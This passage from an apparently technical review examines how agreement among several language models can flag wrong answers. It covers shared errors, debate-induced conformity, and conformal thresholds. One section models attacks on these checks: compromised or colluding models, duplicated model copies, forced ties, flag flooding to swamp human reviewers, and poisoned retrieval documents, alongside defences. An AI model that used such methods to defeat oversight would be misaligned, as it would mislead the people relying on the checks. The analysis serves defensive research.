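In the second row of the earlier table, all five models are wrong on 7.6% of questions. On yes/no questions, $s$ is 1, so the models all give the same wrong answer in these cases, and a unanimous answer is right 85% of the time. If $s$ is 0.5, all five give the same wrong answer on only 0.24% of questions, and a unanimous answer is right more than 99% of the time.

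So consensus works best when models solve the problem separately, fail on different problems, and give different wrong answers when they fail. All four of Liu's models agreed on a wrong answer for 0.4% of MATH problems, 3.0% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions. Matching errors are more likely on MMLU-Pro because the list of options is limited. In two of the six GPQA cases, the grading software had marked a right answer wrong. The other four came from a shared habit or assumption, as with the synchrocyclotron.

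A developer can use the formula to estimate how many unanimous errors to expect. In this simple form, its predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average across seven benchmarks, mostly because it greatly overestimated unanimous errors on MMLU-Pro. A version that allows for several popular wrong answers was off by only 0.9 points. Both versions need the models' accuracy and error correlation. Liu estimates that measuring these would take a few hundred questions with known answers from the same subject.

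On the 2024 AIME problems, Liu found that panels of different models chose the right answer 13 to 17 points more often than repeated samples from one model. But the panels' level of agreement was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC 0.10 to 0.13 lower. This complicates using the same panel for both answering and flagging, though the result comes from only 30 problems and needs repeating.

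### Can a system find shared errors without an answer key?

A little algebra shows the difficulty. Suppose the models give numerical answers, and write model $m$'s answer to question $i$ as

$$Z_{im} = T_i + c_i + e_{im}$$

where $T_i$ is the true value, $c_i$ is the error that all the models share and $e_{im}$ is the model's own error. Subtracting one model's answer from another's leaves only the difference between their own errors. The shared error cancels, so no amount of comparing answers will reveal it.

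*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) applies this argument to models that read loan conditions in company filings, and notes that shared errors can come from the software around the models as well as the models themselves. For example, a program that cuts a crucial page from a filing would mislead every model in the same way. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for AI judges, whose scores and disagreements can't reveal a shared error without an outside reference or extra assumptions. Methods for finding shared errors therefore need something besides the answers.

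One way to find errors that models share, without knowing the correct answers, is to check for contradictions. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error.

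The check misses consistent mistakes. If both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers look like confident, correct ones. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on several datasets. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say "yes", the check found 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. They also prove that the models' verdicts alone can't establish more than this. To learn how many shared errors remain, someone has to check answers against the truth, including some that weren't flagged.

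The method also needs pairs of claims in which exactly one is true. These are easy to write for a comparison of two numbers but much harder for a medical diagnosis or a long explanation.

Gorbett and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to pick out the shared errors among claims that both models accepted. It had an AUROC of 0.82 when its training examples came from the same dataset, but only about 0.65 on new datasets. A classifier trained to tell true claims from false ones did better within a dataset, at 0.90. Adding the second model's internal activity didn't help, so the useful information was signs of error within each model. This approach needs labelled examples close to the intended use and access to internal activity that companies selling closed models don't normally provide.

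A signal that takes less computation is how unexpected one model's answer is under another model's probabilities. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures this by running the first model's answer through a second model. The method needs no labels, and the second model doesn't have to generate any text. On tests of general knowledge, trivia and arithmetic, it outperformed uncertainty measures that use only one model. It should be good at finding confident mistakes that only one model makes. It is much less useful for errors the models share, because the second model is likely to give the same wrong answer a high probability.

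Outside evidence can test a misconception directly. In *Unanimously Wrong*, the main tests drew eight answers to each medical question from one small model, Qwen3-8B. When all eight agreed, the system searched a medical library for documents that might support a different answer, then asked the model again with those documents. This overturned 14% to 27% of the wrong consensuses and 3% to 6% of the right ones. Most wrong consensuses remained, but a changed answer was a useful warning that the original might be wrong.

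The system combined this test with a check on whether the eight explanations supported one another. It used labelled questions to set a threshold for the combined score, then answered a little over half of the unanimous questions. Its error rate on those was 9.0%, compared with 13.4% across all the unanimous questions. The improvement is modest for a method that needs a relevant library, labelled questions and at least nine extra model calls per question. All the answers came from one model, so we can't tell from these results how well the test would work on a mixed panel.

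The last approach is to choose models that share fewer errors. Picking them from different developers helps only modestly. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different ones, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues found a larger drop, from 0.36 to 0.26, with one of their methods for reading the models' internal activity. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

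The reason is that two models will sometimes be wrong together even if their errors are independent. If both have an error rate $p$, they are both wrong with probability

$$p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

If two models each have an error rate of 30% and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both are wrong 17.4% of the time, with 9 percentage points from chance overlap and 8.4 from correlation. Lowering the correlation to 0.3 reduces the total only to 15.3%. Lowering both error rates to 25% while keeping the correlation at 0.4 reduces it to 13.8%.

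In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compare models by measuring their replies instead of using the developer's name. They collect replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measure how well a file-compression program shrinks two models' replies together. If the models write in similar patterns, the program can reuse patterns from one reply when it compresses the other. Tieman and Markou then adjust for the length of the replies and the characters used.

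Pairs of models that were less alike on this measure tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, though the link was modest. Five-model panels chosen for diversity gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for panels of similar ability. The measure requires a large set of replies from each model but no answer key. It can help a developer choose a panel, but it can't show which of that panel's unanimous answers are wrong.

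## How can discussion or a compromised model distort the flags?

Both flags work best when each model answers separately and without tampering. The top probability and the margin can change for reasons unrelated to which answer is right if the models see one another's answers before the system counts them, or if an attacker controls a model or the documents it reads.

### What one round of debate does to disagreement

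In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, measured how debate changes the vote margin. Seven models from seven providers, including GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku and Qwen3-max, judged whether 600 short computer programs were correct. Other models had written the programs, and a full set of tests showed which were correct. The judges first voted independently. In each of three further rounds, every judge saw the other six verdicts from the previous round, with up to 400 characters of reasoning from each, and voted again.

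Before the debate, a narrow vote margin was a useful warning. The majority was right on 65.3% of the 98 programs that split the judges 4–3, compared with 85.5% of the rest. Flagging the 4–3 splits would have sent about a sixth of the programs for checking and caught about a third of the errors.

One round of debate removed most of the disagreement. The table covers the 291 programs for which every judge gave a readable verdict in all four rounds.

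| Round | Unanimous | 4–3 splits | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 39.5% | 10 | 91.8% |
| 1 | 95.2% | 2 | 92.4% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 0 | 92.4% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 0 | 92.4% |

The rise in accuracy comes from only two programs, and the remaining errors became much harder to find. Before the debate, the majority was wrong on 24 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, it was wrong on 22, all by unanimous vote. Flagging every program with any dissent would have caught two-thirds of the errors before the debate, but would have required checking 176 programs. After the debate, the same rule would have caught none of the errors.

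Two repeats of the first debate round also ended with 94% to 95% of verdicts unanimous. In a smaller test on 141 mathematics problems, one round raised unanimity from 73.8% to 97.2% and the number of unanimous errors from one to seven.

These results mostly describe easy cases. Shu dropped a program as soon as any judge's reply was unreadable, which removed 277 of the 600 in the first round of debate alone. The judges had split 4–3 on 31.1% of the dropped programs, compared with 3.7% of the remaining ones. The original majority had been right on 70.8% of the dropped programs and 92.0% of the remaining ones. Shu compared the same programs throughout, because comparing all 600 before the debate with only the remaining programs afterwards would have exaggerated the rise in unanimity by about 13 points.

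One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, contributed to 256 of the 277 losses. Without it, unanimity among the other six still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round, though oddly only 298 programs then had readable verdicts throughout. The effect of debate on the most contested programs remains largely unknown. An unreadable reply may be a reason to check an answer.

### Did the judges persuade one another?

Shu reran the first debate round in three simpler forms, starting from the same initial votes. In one, each judge was asked to take a careful second look, with no information about the other judges. In another, judges saw the others' real verdicts but not their reasons. In the third, they saw random verdicts with stock reasons, and each random verdict had an 82% chance of being "correct" regardless of the program. The table covers the 280 programs with readable verdicts in every version. The last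 two percentages are calculated from Shu's other figures.

| What the judges saw | Unanimous |
|---|---|
| First vote, before any of this | 43.2% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| Only a request to look again | 83.6% |
| Real verdicts without reasons | 89.6% |
| Real verdicts with reasons | 93.9% |

The second look alone produced 79.6% of the rise seen in the full debate. Adding the reasons to the real verdicts raised unanimity by only 4.3 points (confidence interval 0.7 to 8.1). Even that small gain may not come from persuasion, since the reasons also made the prompt longer. On the other hand, a 400-character limit may have cut off some good arguments.

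In the full debate, 96.3% of the changed verdicts moved towards the majority that the judge had seen. Many of these changes probably weren't due to conformity and would have gone the same way if the judge had seen no other verdicts, because the second look changed about as many verdicts and also made most panels unanimous.

With random verdicts, 89.5% of the changes followed the displayed majority, which Shu takes as a sign that the judges follow whatever they see. The test is weaker than it sounds, because the judges could have matched the majority just by shifting towards "correct". When each of six verdicts has an 82% chance of being "correct", the majority is "correct" about 92% of the time and "incorrect" about 1% of the time.

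*One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) provides better evidence of social pressure. Open models answered multiple-choice questions and then saw only how many peers had chosen a different option, with no arguments. They abandoned right answers about 2.2 times as often when the peers were unanimously wrong as when the peers were divided.

In groups that kept revising, the result depended on whether most models started with the right answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, groups that began mostly right reached a correct consensus 71% to 100% of the time, depending on the run, compared with 0% to 32% for groups that began mostly wrong. Increasing the group from 6 to 24 models made no difference.

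A system can't easily undo this damage. Changing an answer is harmful exactly when the first answer was right, so a filter that blocks only harmful changes would need to know which first answers were right. The best signals Hu found for this had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.89, depending on the model and the questions.

### Recording the flags before the discussion

Shu also tested whether outside evidence could correct the panel if it replaced one judge's vote. With an odd number of judges and two possible verdicts, replacing one vote can change the result only when the majority leads by one vote. One replacement changes the number of "correct" votes by at most one, and with seven judges the majority changes only when that number moves between three and four. A 5–2 vote can become 4–3, which leaves the verdict unchanged.

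The evidence was the result of running a fifth of each program's tests. Shu substituted it for each of the seven judges' votes in turn on the 291 programs, making 2,037 substitutions per round. Before the debate, eight substitutions changed the panel's verdict, all for the better. These eight came from only two programs, where replacing any of the four majority judges changed the verdict. After each round of debate, no substitution changed a verdict. A system that lets a failed test overrule the judges avoids this problem, but it still has to decide which programs to test, and after the debate the votes no longer help with that.

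The system should record each model's first answer, the top probability and the margin before any model sees another's answer or reconsiders its own. The models can then debate, and the system can return the answer they reach while keeping the original flags. Using fewer debate rounds would help little, because 93% of the rise in unanimity came in the first round.

If a model might wait to see the others' answers before choosing its own, the system can use a commit-and-reveal procedure. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses one for groups that audit AI reasoning. Each auditor first submits a hash, a short code computed from its vote that doesn't disclose the vote. Once all the hashes are in, the auditors reveal their votes, and anyone can check that each vote matches its hash.

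Disagreement that remains after a debate still deserves attention. *Minority Sentinel* (He, 2026) reports that when three different models were still divided, the minority was right in roughly one case in four. A small classifier trained on records of the debates was right 81.2% of the time when it overturned a majority. A language model doing the same job overturned more wrong majorities but did more harm than good overall.

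Other researchers try to limit conformity during the debate. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) train a controller to choose which peers each model reads, and they report better accuracy than existing debate methods. That wouldn't by itself make the final margin a good warning, so the first votes are worth keeping here too.

### How far can one compromised model move the margin?

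An attacker might control one model in a linear pool, perhaps through a hidden instruction. If that model has weight $w$ and switches from certainty about A to certainty about B, the pooled probability of A falls by $w$ and that of B rises by $w$, so the gap between them changes by $2w$. By the earlier stability bound, this is the largest change in the gap that the model can cause by changing its report.

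With five equally weighted models, $2w$ is 0.4, so only an observed margin above 0.4 guarantees that the leader would be the same if any one compromised model had reported honestly. The system can apply this test without knowing which model is compromised. With $k$ compromised models out of $n$ equally weighted ones, the margin must be above $2k/n$. The illustrative margin threshold of 0.15 therefore protects against one compromised model only if the pool has at least 14 equally weighted models.

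Rules that multiply probabilities give a single model much more power than a linear pool does. Suppose four models give A 0.9 and B 0.1, while a compromised fifth gives A 0.0001 and B 0.9999. The linear pool puts A ahead by 0.72 to 0.28. Under multiplication, the first four models together favour A by 6,561 to 1 and the fifth favours B by 9,999 to 1, so B wins with a probability of 0.60 and a margin of 0.21. Neither flag is raised at the illustrative thresholds of 0.5 for probability and 0.15 for margin. A system can prevent this by limiting how extreme any reported probability may be. If no model could report less than 0.01, A would win by 66 to 1.

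The weights also need protection. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), where "Byzantine" means that members may misbehave in any way, criticises an earlier voting method for relying on each agent's stated confidence, since a compromised agent can claim to be certain. It proposes that the agents receiving an answer assess how far to trust it. Weights based on test questions are harder to fake, although a model could still behave well on the test and badly later.

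An attacker who adds a new vote for B narrows A's lead by one, half as much as an attacker who takes over an existing model and switches its vote from A to B. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) uses the effect of added votes to work out when a system can stop collecting them. A leader is safe once its lead is larger than the total weight of the votes still to come. If three answers have six, five and one votes and four votes remain, the third answer can't win, but the second can still overtake the first.

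Compromised agents can also change the result by forcing a tie. Xu and Ounis (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, found this weakness while auditing their own voting system. Eight honest agents had voted 5–3 that the evidence for a claim was insufficient. Two compromised agents then voted that the evidence supported the claim, making it 5–5. The system didn't check the margin, and its published tie-breaking order favoured "support", so it certified the answer that most honest agents had rejected.

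Xu and Ounis now require a lead of at least one vote. In their tests, this eliminated certified results that contradicted the honest agents' choice and reduced how often the system reached a decision by at most two percentage points. But a one-vote lead guarantees little against two compromised agents. If the honest agents split 4–3, two compromised votes can give the minority answer a 5–4 win. The guarantee requires a lead larger than the number of compromised agents, because the leader then stays ahead even without their votes.

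### Why diffuse answers are cheap to capture

Compromised models that cooperate need only outvote the most popular honest answer. Suppose two of six honest models agree on an answer and the other four each give a different one. Three colluding models that back the same wrong answer then win with three of the nine votes. If all six honest models had agreed, the wrong answer would have needed seven votes to win.

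The attack needs even fewer colluding models if any wrong answer will do. Two of them can reach three votes by choosing a wrong answer that an honest model has already proposed.

In the three-model attack, the top probability by vote share is 0.33 and the margin is 0.11, so both flags mark the answer as unstable. A plurality rule, which returns the answer with the most votes, would still accept the wrong answer. The next table shows the effect of adding more attacking models.

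| Colluding models | Top probability | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.11 | Fails both |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Fails on top probability only |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.27 | Fails on top probability only |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.33 | Passes both |

The margin flag alone would stop three colluding models but not four. With a top-probability threshold of 0.5, the attackers must supply at least half of all the votes, so they need at least as many models as there are honest ones. This is a strong reason to keep a top-probability flag in systems whose honest models often give scattered answers.

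Once attackers have a majority, no rule that uses only the final answers can help. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) proves a version of this. Suppose five models vote 3–2. In one case, three honest models are right and two compromised models back a wrong answer. In another, two honest models are right and three compromised models back the wrong answer. A rule that treats all models and all answers alike can't distinguish these cases, so if it succeeds in the first, it must fail in the second. The top probability is 0.6 and the margin is 0.2 in both.

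Reading the models' reasoning can resolve the deadlock. In the paper's experiments, some of the five models received a private instruction that favoured a particular wrong answer. The models took turns adding short passages to one shared solution, so an honest model could correct a mistake before the solution was finished. The system ran several such collaborations and voted on their results. This was substantially more accurate than ordinary voting when most of the models had the bad instruction. When only a minority had a milder form of the instruction, the two methods had about the same average accuracy.

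Discussion can therefore improve the answer when the votes are least trustworthy. This is another reason to store the first votes for the flags and use a separate discussion to settle the answer.

### Copies and deliberate disagreement

An attacker can create a bloc from a single model by entering it under several names. A developer can do this by accident, for example by buying access to the same underlying model from two companies. In a linear pool the copies' weights add up, so three copies in a pool of ten equally weighted members can move the margin by up to 0.6.

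Copies also make agreement look stronger than it is. Suppose five different models split 2–1–1–1. The top probability is 0.40, so the answer gets a flag. If four copies of a model that chose the leading answer are added, that answer has six votes out of nine, a top probability of 0.67 and a margin of 0.56. It now triggers neither flag, although the copies added no new information. One precaution is to give all versions of a model a single shared weight. Another is to look for pairs of models that make nearly all the same mistakes on questions with known answers.

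An attacker may also want the flags to fire. Suppose the margin flag fires below 0.15, and five equally weighted models would all give A 0.68 and B 0.32, a margin of 0.36. If one model is compromised and reports certainty about B, the combined probabilities become 0.54 for A and 0.46 for B, and the flag fires. With the same threshold and number of models, one compromised model can trigger the flag on any two-candidate question where the honest margin would have been below about 0.44.

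The answer in this example is still A, but someone now has to check it. If reviewers can handle 100 cases a day and the attacker raises the number of flags from 80 to 400, at least three-quarters of the flagged answers will go unchecked, possibly including a harmful one.

A developer can check whether one model is causing most of the flags by recalculating them with each model left out in turn. If removing one model clears most of the flags, that model should be investigated. It shouldn't lose its vote automatically, because an honest model that is often right when the others are wrong would produce the same pattern.

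### When the attacker controls the documents

Many systems search for relevant documents and give them to a language model along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker can influence the answer by publishing a misleading web page, without access to any model. If all the models read the same page, they may all repeat its false claim and produce a top probability and margin close to 1. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) makes this point about groups of agents, which can amplify corrupted text together when they share it, so adding more agents is not a defence by itself.

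*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a defence called RobustRAG. In its basic form, the model answers the question once for each retrieved passage, seeing only that passage, and the system combines the answers. One corrupted passage can therefore directly influence only one of those answers.

For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote. If an attacker can insert $k$ passages, the answer that wins among the benign passages is safe when its vote margin is greater than $k$, because the attacker can add at most $k$ votes to the runner-up.

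Longer answers need a token-by-token method. At each step, the model computes next-token probabilities from each passage separately, and the system adds them up for each possible token. If the gap between the two highest totals is above a threshold $\eta$, the system writes the leading token. Otherwise it writes the token that the model would have chosen without the passages. This is a margin flag with an automatic fallback, applied to tokens instead of whole answers.

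The guarantee rests on a simple limit. A passage can add between 0 and 1 to any token's total, so $k$ inserted passages can change the gap between two tokens by at most $k$. Let $g$ be the gap between the top two tokens when only the honest passages count. If $\eta$ is at least $k$ and $g$ is above zero, there are three possibilities:

| Gap among honest passages | What the system writes |
|---|---|
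| $g > \eta + k$ | Always the leading token |
| $\eta - k < g \le \eta + k$ | The leading token or the fallback |
| $g \le \eta - k$ | Always the fallback |

With a threshold of 4 and one inserted passage, the system always outputs the leading token if the gap is above 5 and always uses the fallback if the gap is 3 or less. Between those values, the attacker may be able to trigger or prevent the fallback but can't insert its own token. If the threshold is lower than the number of inserted passages, $k$, the attacker could insert its own token when the gap is small.

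Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on samples of 100 questions, with ten passages per question, one of them corrupted. On multiple-choice questions, it guaranteed a correct answer for 69% to 71%, whatever the corrupted passage contained. For short written answers, the guarantee covered only 26% to 38% of questions, although accuracy without an attack was 53% to 71%. The guarantee assumes the worst possible attack, so it understates how well the system usually does. Under two known types of attack, ordinary retrieval gave the attacker's chosen answer on up to 97% of the short-answer questions, compared with at most 15% for RobustRAG. The main tests used Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, which are now old and small.

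Later defences select trustworthy documents before the model writes its final answer, instead of checking the gap as it writes. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) argue in *ReliabilityRAG* that RobustRAG loses too much information by reducing documents to keywords or token probabilities. Their system gets a separate answer from each document, uses another model to find contradictions between the answers, and keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't conflict. When two sets are the same size, it chooses the one with higher-ranked search results, since those are harder for an attacker to plant.

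*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares small groups of documents. It represents each group as a point in space, finds the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the points, and uses the group at its centre. This requires more than half of the groups to be free of corrupted text. For example, ten documents form 45 possible pairs. Two corrupted documents leave 28 clean pairs, which is enough, but three leave only 21. In one test with a fifth of the retrieved texts corrupted, the attack succeeded 1% of the time and accuracy was 71%.

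*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these defences, is designed to stop attackers who plant several documents that support one another. It measures how each document changes the internal activity of a separate model and removes the documents whose effect differs from the majority's. Its guarantee holds only if fewer than half of the retrieved documents are corrupted and those documents have a measurably different effect from the rest.

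Tan and colleagues describe an earlier attack in which a single "blocker" document made a system refuse to answer a chosen question. If a system treats refusals as a lack of support, such a document could send that question to reviewers every time someone asks it.

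## Where should the thresholds be set?

The thresholds of 0.5 and 0.15 in the earlier examples were only illustrations. A useful threshold for the top probability depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and how much work it takes to check an answer.

### Working from costs

Suppose a wrong answer costs $L$, a check costs $c$, and a check corrects a share $d$ of errors. Without a check, the expected loss is $(1-p_1)L$. A check removes a share $d$ of that loss, so it is worth its price when

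$$(1-p_1)\,d\,L > c, \quad\text{or}\quad p_1 < 1-\frac{c}{dL}$$

With $L = 100$, $c = 5$ and $d = 0.8$, the system should check every answer whose top probability is below 0.9375. At 0.90, a check saves 8 on average and costs 5. At 0.95, it saves only 4.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Cost of a check | Share of errors corrected | Check below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.9375 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.994 |
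| 10 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.375 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

No single cut-off works for every case, because these costs differ between systems and even between questions. A wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong film release date. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes Chow's rule with a rejection cost $c(x)$ that varies by case, so the rule rejects an answer when its top probability is at or below $1 - c(x)$. The formula above gives this threshold when $L$ and $d$ are both 1.

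The formula assumes that a check never replaces a right answer with a wrong one. If checks did this to 2% of right answers, the threshold in the main example would fall from 0.9375 to about 0.915.

The formula for the top-probability threshold doesn't include the margin. For a linear pool, the margin threshold can come from the stability bound. If a reworded prompt can move the models' probabilities by 0.05 on average, the leading answer is guaranteed to stay ahead only if its margin is above 0.10. But an answer with a top probability of 0.9375 has a margin of at least 0.875. A margin flag can therefore add cases only when the top-probability threshold is close to 0.5, which happens when errors do little harm or checks take a lot of work.

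The rule depends on calibration because it uses $1 - p_1$ as the chance of an error. In Rozza and colleagues' system, the top probability averaged 0.991, but only 76.9% of the answers were right. If every answer had a top probability of 0.991, the rule would skip every check, even though each check would cost 5 and save about 18 on average.

The probabilities don't have to be accurate everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on whether a probability is above or below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, a true probability of 0.88 leads to the same decision as one of 0.96.

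A developer can also skip the conversion to probabilities and choose the cut-off with the lowest cost on labelled questions. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) does this for content moderation, where a person reviews any decision that scores below the cut-off. The paper weighs the cost of missed errors against the cost of review (reviewers' time multiplied by their hourly pay) and tunes the cut-off on cases set aside for tuning.

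The five answers used to illustrate AUROC had top probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40. Only the first and third were right. At the costs in the main example, checking none costs 300, checking all five costs 85 on average, and checking all but the first costs 80. The best cut-off is therefore between 0.90 and 0.95, though a real system would need far more than five cases to find it.

Producing the answers costs money too. Some systems use a cascade, in which a small model answers first and passes hard questions to a larger one. In *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, Zellinger and Liu (2025) let the small model decline a question instead of always passing it on. Small and large models tend to fail on the same questions, so this often avoided a wasted call to the large model. On average across six benchmarks, early abstention reduced costs by 13.0% and the error rate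 by 5.0%, but raised the abstention rate by 4.1%.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

Split conformal prediction uses any score, calibrated or not, to build a list of candidates that contains the right answer at a chosen rate. Wang and colleagues apply it to a debate among Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B, in a method they call Conformal Social Choice. The method combines the models' reported probabilities in an equal-weight linear pool.

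1. Run the whole system on $n$ questions with known answers, and record the pooled probability of each right answer, whether or not it was in the lead.
2. Give each question a score of 1 minus that probability, so a high score means the right answer had little support.
3. Choose a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. Call it $q$.
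4. Set the threshold $t = 1 - q$. For each new question, keep every candidate whose pooled probability is at least $t$.

Suppose there are 19 labelled questions and the permitted miss rate is 10%. The position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so $q$ is the second-highest score and $t$ is the second-lowest probability assigned to a right answer. If the two lowest probabilities are 0.08 and 0.22, $t$ is 0.22.

If a new question comes from the same source as the 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. In 18 of those places, the right answer has a probability of at least 0.22 and stays on the list. This doesn't depend on the probabilities being accurate. Poor probabilities make the lists longer, but the lists still contain the right answer at the chosen rate.

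The system acts on its own if one candidate remains, sends the shortlist to a person if several do, and orders a full review if none does. Here are the results for four belief states when $t$ is 0.22.

| Belief state | Candidates kept | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.12, 0.08 | 1 | Act |
| 0.46, 0.35, 0.19 | 2 | Escalate |
| 0.30, then seven at 0.10 | 1 | Act |
| Ten at 0.10 | 0 | Full review |

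The rule uses both top probability and margin. It accepts an answer only when $p_1 \ge t$ and $p_2 < t$, and the second condition is equivalent to a margin above $p_1 - t$. In the third row, it accepts an answer that has a 70% chance of being wrong (if the probabilities are calibrated), because no other answer reaches the threshold.

If $t$ is above 0.5, two candidates can't both reach it, so the second condition is always met and only the top probability matters. A close contest of 0.52 to 0.45 would produce an empty list and a full review, even though the belief state clearly identifies the two serious candidates.

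When $t$ is very low, only the runner-up matters. With ten options, the leader always has at least 0.1, so it passes any threshold up to 0.1. Thresholds were usually this low in Wang and colleagues' main test, which covered eight subjects from MMLU-Pro and set a separate threshold for each. After three rounds of debate, with a permitted miss rate of 5%, $t$ was 0.26 in mathematics but between 0.003 and 0.027 in the other seven subjects. The models were wrong more often in those seven, and when they were wrong they often gave the right answer almost no probability. The threshold had to be low enough to include many of these right answers in order to keep the right answer on 95% of the lists.

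With a permitted miss rate of 10%, the mathematics threshold rose to 0.87, so there only the top probability counted.

### How many errors did it catch?

After the last round, all three models agreed on a wrong answer for 586 of the 4,158 test questions. Their reported probabilities still showed some uncertainty, and at the 5% level Conformal Social Choice flagged 81.9% of these questions by keeping more than one candidate answer.

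It also flagged 31.9% of the 3,434 unanimous right answers, or about 2.3 right answers for every error it caught. Of the unanimous answers it didn't flag, 4.3% were wrong, compared with 14.6% of all unanimous answers. The results varied greatly by subject.

| Subject | Threshold $t$ | Wrong consensus flagged | Right consensus flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.003 | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| Health | 0.008 | 88.1% | 69.3% |
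| Chemistry | 0.010 | 82.5% | 18.8% |
| Physics | 0.027 | 70.7% | 8.4% |
| Mathematics | 0.260 | 11.4% | 0.6% |

In law, the method caught nearly every error by flagging nearly every answer. It was far more selective in chemistry and physics.

Wang and colleagues also tested simpler rules on the same pooled probabilities. One flagged any answer with a top probability below 0.95. Two others used top-probability and entropy thresholds tuned on the labelled half of the data, aiming for at least 95% accuracy among accepted answers. The last column below applies the example costs of 100 for a wrong answer and 5 for a check that corrects 80% of errors.

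| Rule | Wrong consensus flagged | Right consensus flagged | Average cost per unanimous answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0% | 0% | 14.6 |
| Check everything | 100% | 100% | 7.9 |
| Conformal Social Choice | 81.9% | 31.9% | 7.0 |
| Top probability below 0.95 | 79.4% | 26.8% | 7.0 |
| Tuned top probability | 79.7% | 33.5% | 7.3 |
| Tuned entropy | 80.0% | 35.1% | 7.3 |

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the simple thresholds caught about as many errors. At these costs, all four flagging rules are much better than checking nothing but only slightly better than checking everything.

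An even simpler rule, flagging every question on which the models disagreed before the debate, would have done almost as well. It would have caught 469 of the 586 questions that ended in wrong consensus (80%), but it would also have flagged at least 39% of the unanimous right answers.

The fixed threshold of 0.95 was clearly better in mathematics, where it flagged 60.0% of the wrong consensuses and 6.3% of the right ones. At the example costs, checking the roughly 61 flagged answers would cost about 305 and save about 1,680. Conformal Social Choice flagged so few answers because the models were already right about 94% of the time, so lists with a single candidate came close to the 95% target. That target is for how often the list includes the right answer, not how many errors the system catches.

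The conformal method's advantages are its guarantee and the shortlist it gives the reviewer. The shortlist is more useful in chemistry, where it averaged 1.8 of the ten options, than in law, where it averaged 6.9.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to average coverage at a round fixed in advance. If new questions come from the same source as the labelled ones, the list at the 5% level will contain the right answer for at least 95% of them on average. When Wang and colleagues repeated the random split of their data 20 times, average coverage was between 94.4% and 95.6% for every subject and round.

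This doesn't mean that 95% of the accepted answers are right. *Classification with Reject Option* derives their error rate for questions with two options. An empty list always misses the right answer and a list with both options never does, so every other miss comes from a list with one candidate. If $\varepsilon$ is the overall miss rate, the error rate among accepted answers is

$$\frac{\varepsilon - P(\text{empty})}{P(\text{single})}$$

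Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 5%, coverage is 95%, and no list is empty. If 90% of the lists have one candidate, 5.6% of the accepted answers are wrong. If only 20% of the lists have one candidate, 25% of the accepted answers are wrong, even though coverage is the same.

With more than two options, longer lists can also miss the right answer, so the formula gives an upper limit on the error rate among single-candidate lists. In engineering, 26.8% of the lists had one candidate before the debate. A 5% miss rate would have allowed up to 19% of those answers to be wrong, but only 3.1% were.

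For two-option questions, a developer can also use the formula to estimate the error rate of accepted answers without labelling them. If 1,000 new questions produce 20 empty lists and 600 single-answer lists at the 5% level, the estimated error rate is (50 − 20)/600, or 5%. This estimate is less reliable when the threshold was chosen using a small set of labelled questions.

The guarantee also doesn't cover a system that stops the debate as soon as a round leaves only one candidate, because it gets several chances to accept a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues tested this rule without claiming a guarantee for it. It settled only 6.2% of the law questions. Of those it settled before the last round, 90.0% were right, compared with 67.9% when the debate stopped as soon as the models agreed.

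A stricter guarantee can make the lists too long to be useful. At the 1% level, the final lists in law averaged 9.2 of the ten options, and none narrowed to a single candidate. Debate sometimes made the lists longer. In psychology, the average grew from 6.0 options before the debate to 8.7 after it, because when models settle on a wrong answer, the right one's probability falls towards zero, and the threshold has to drop almost to zero to include it.

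### Estimating reliability from similar past cases

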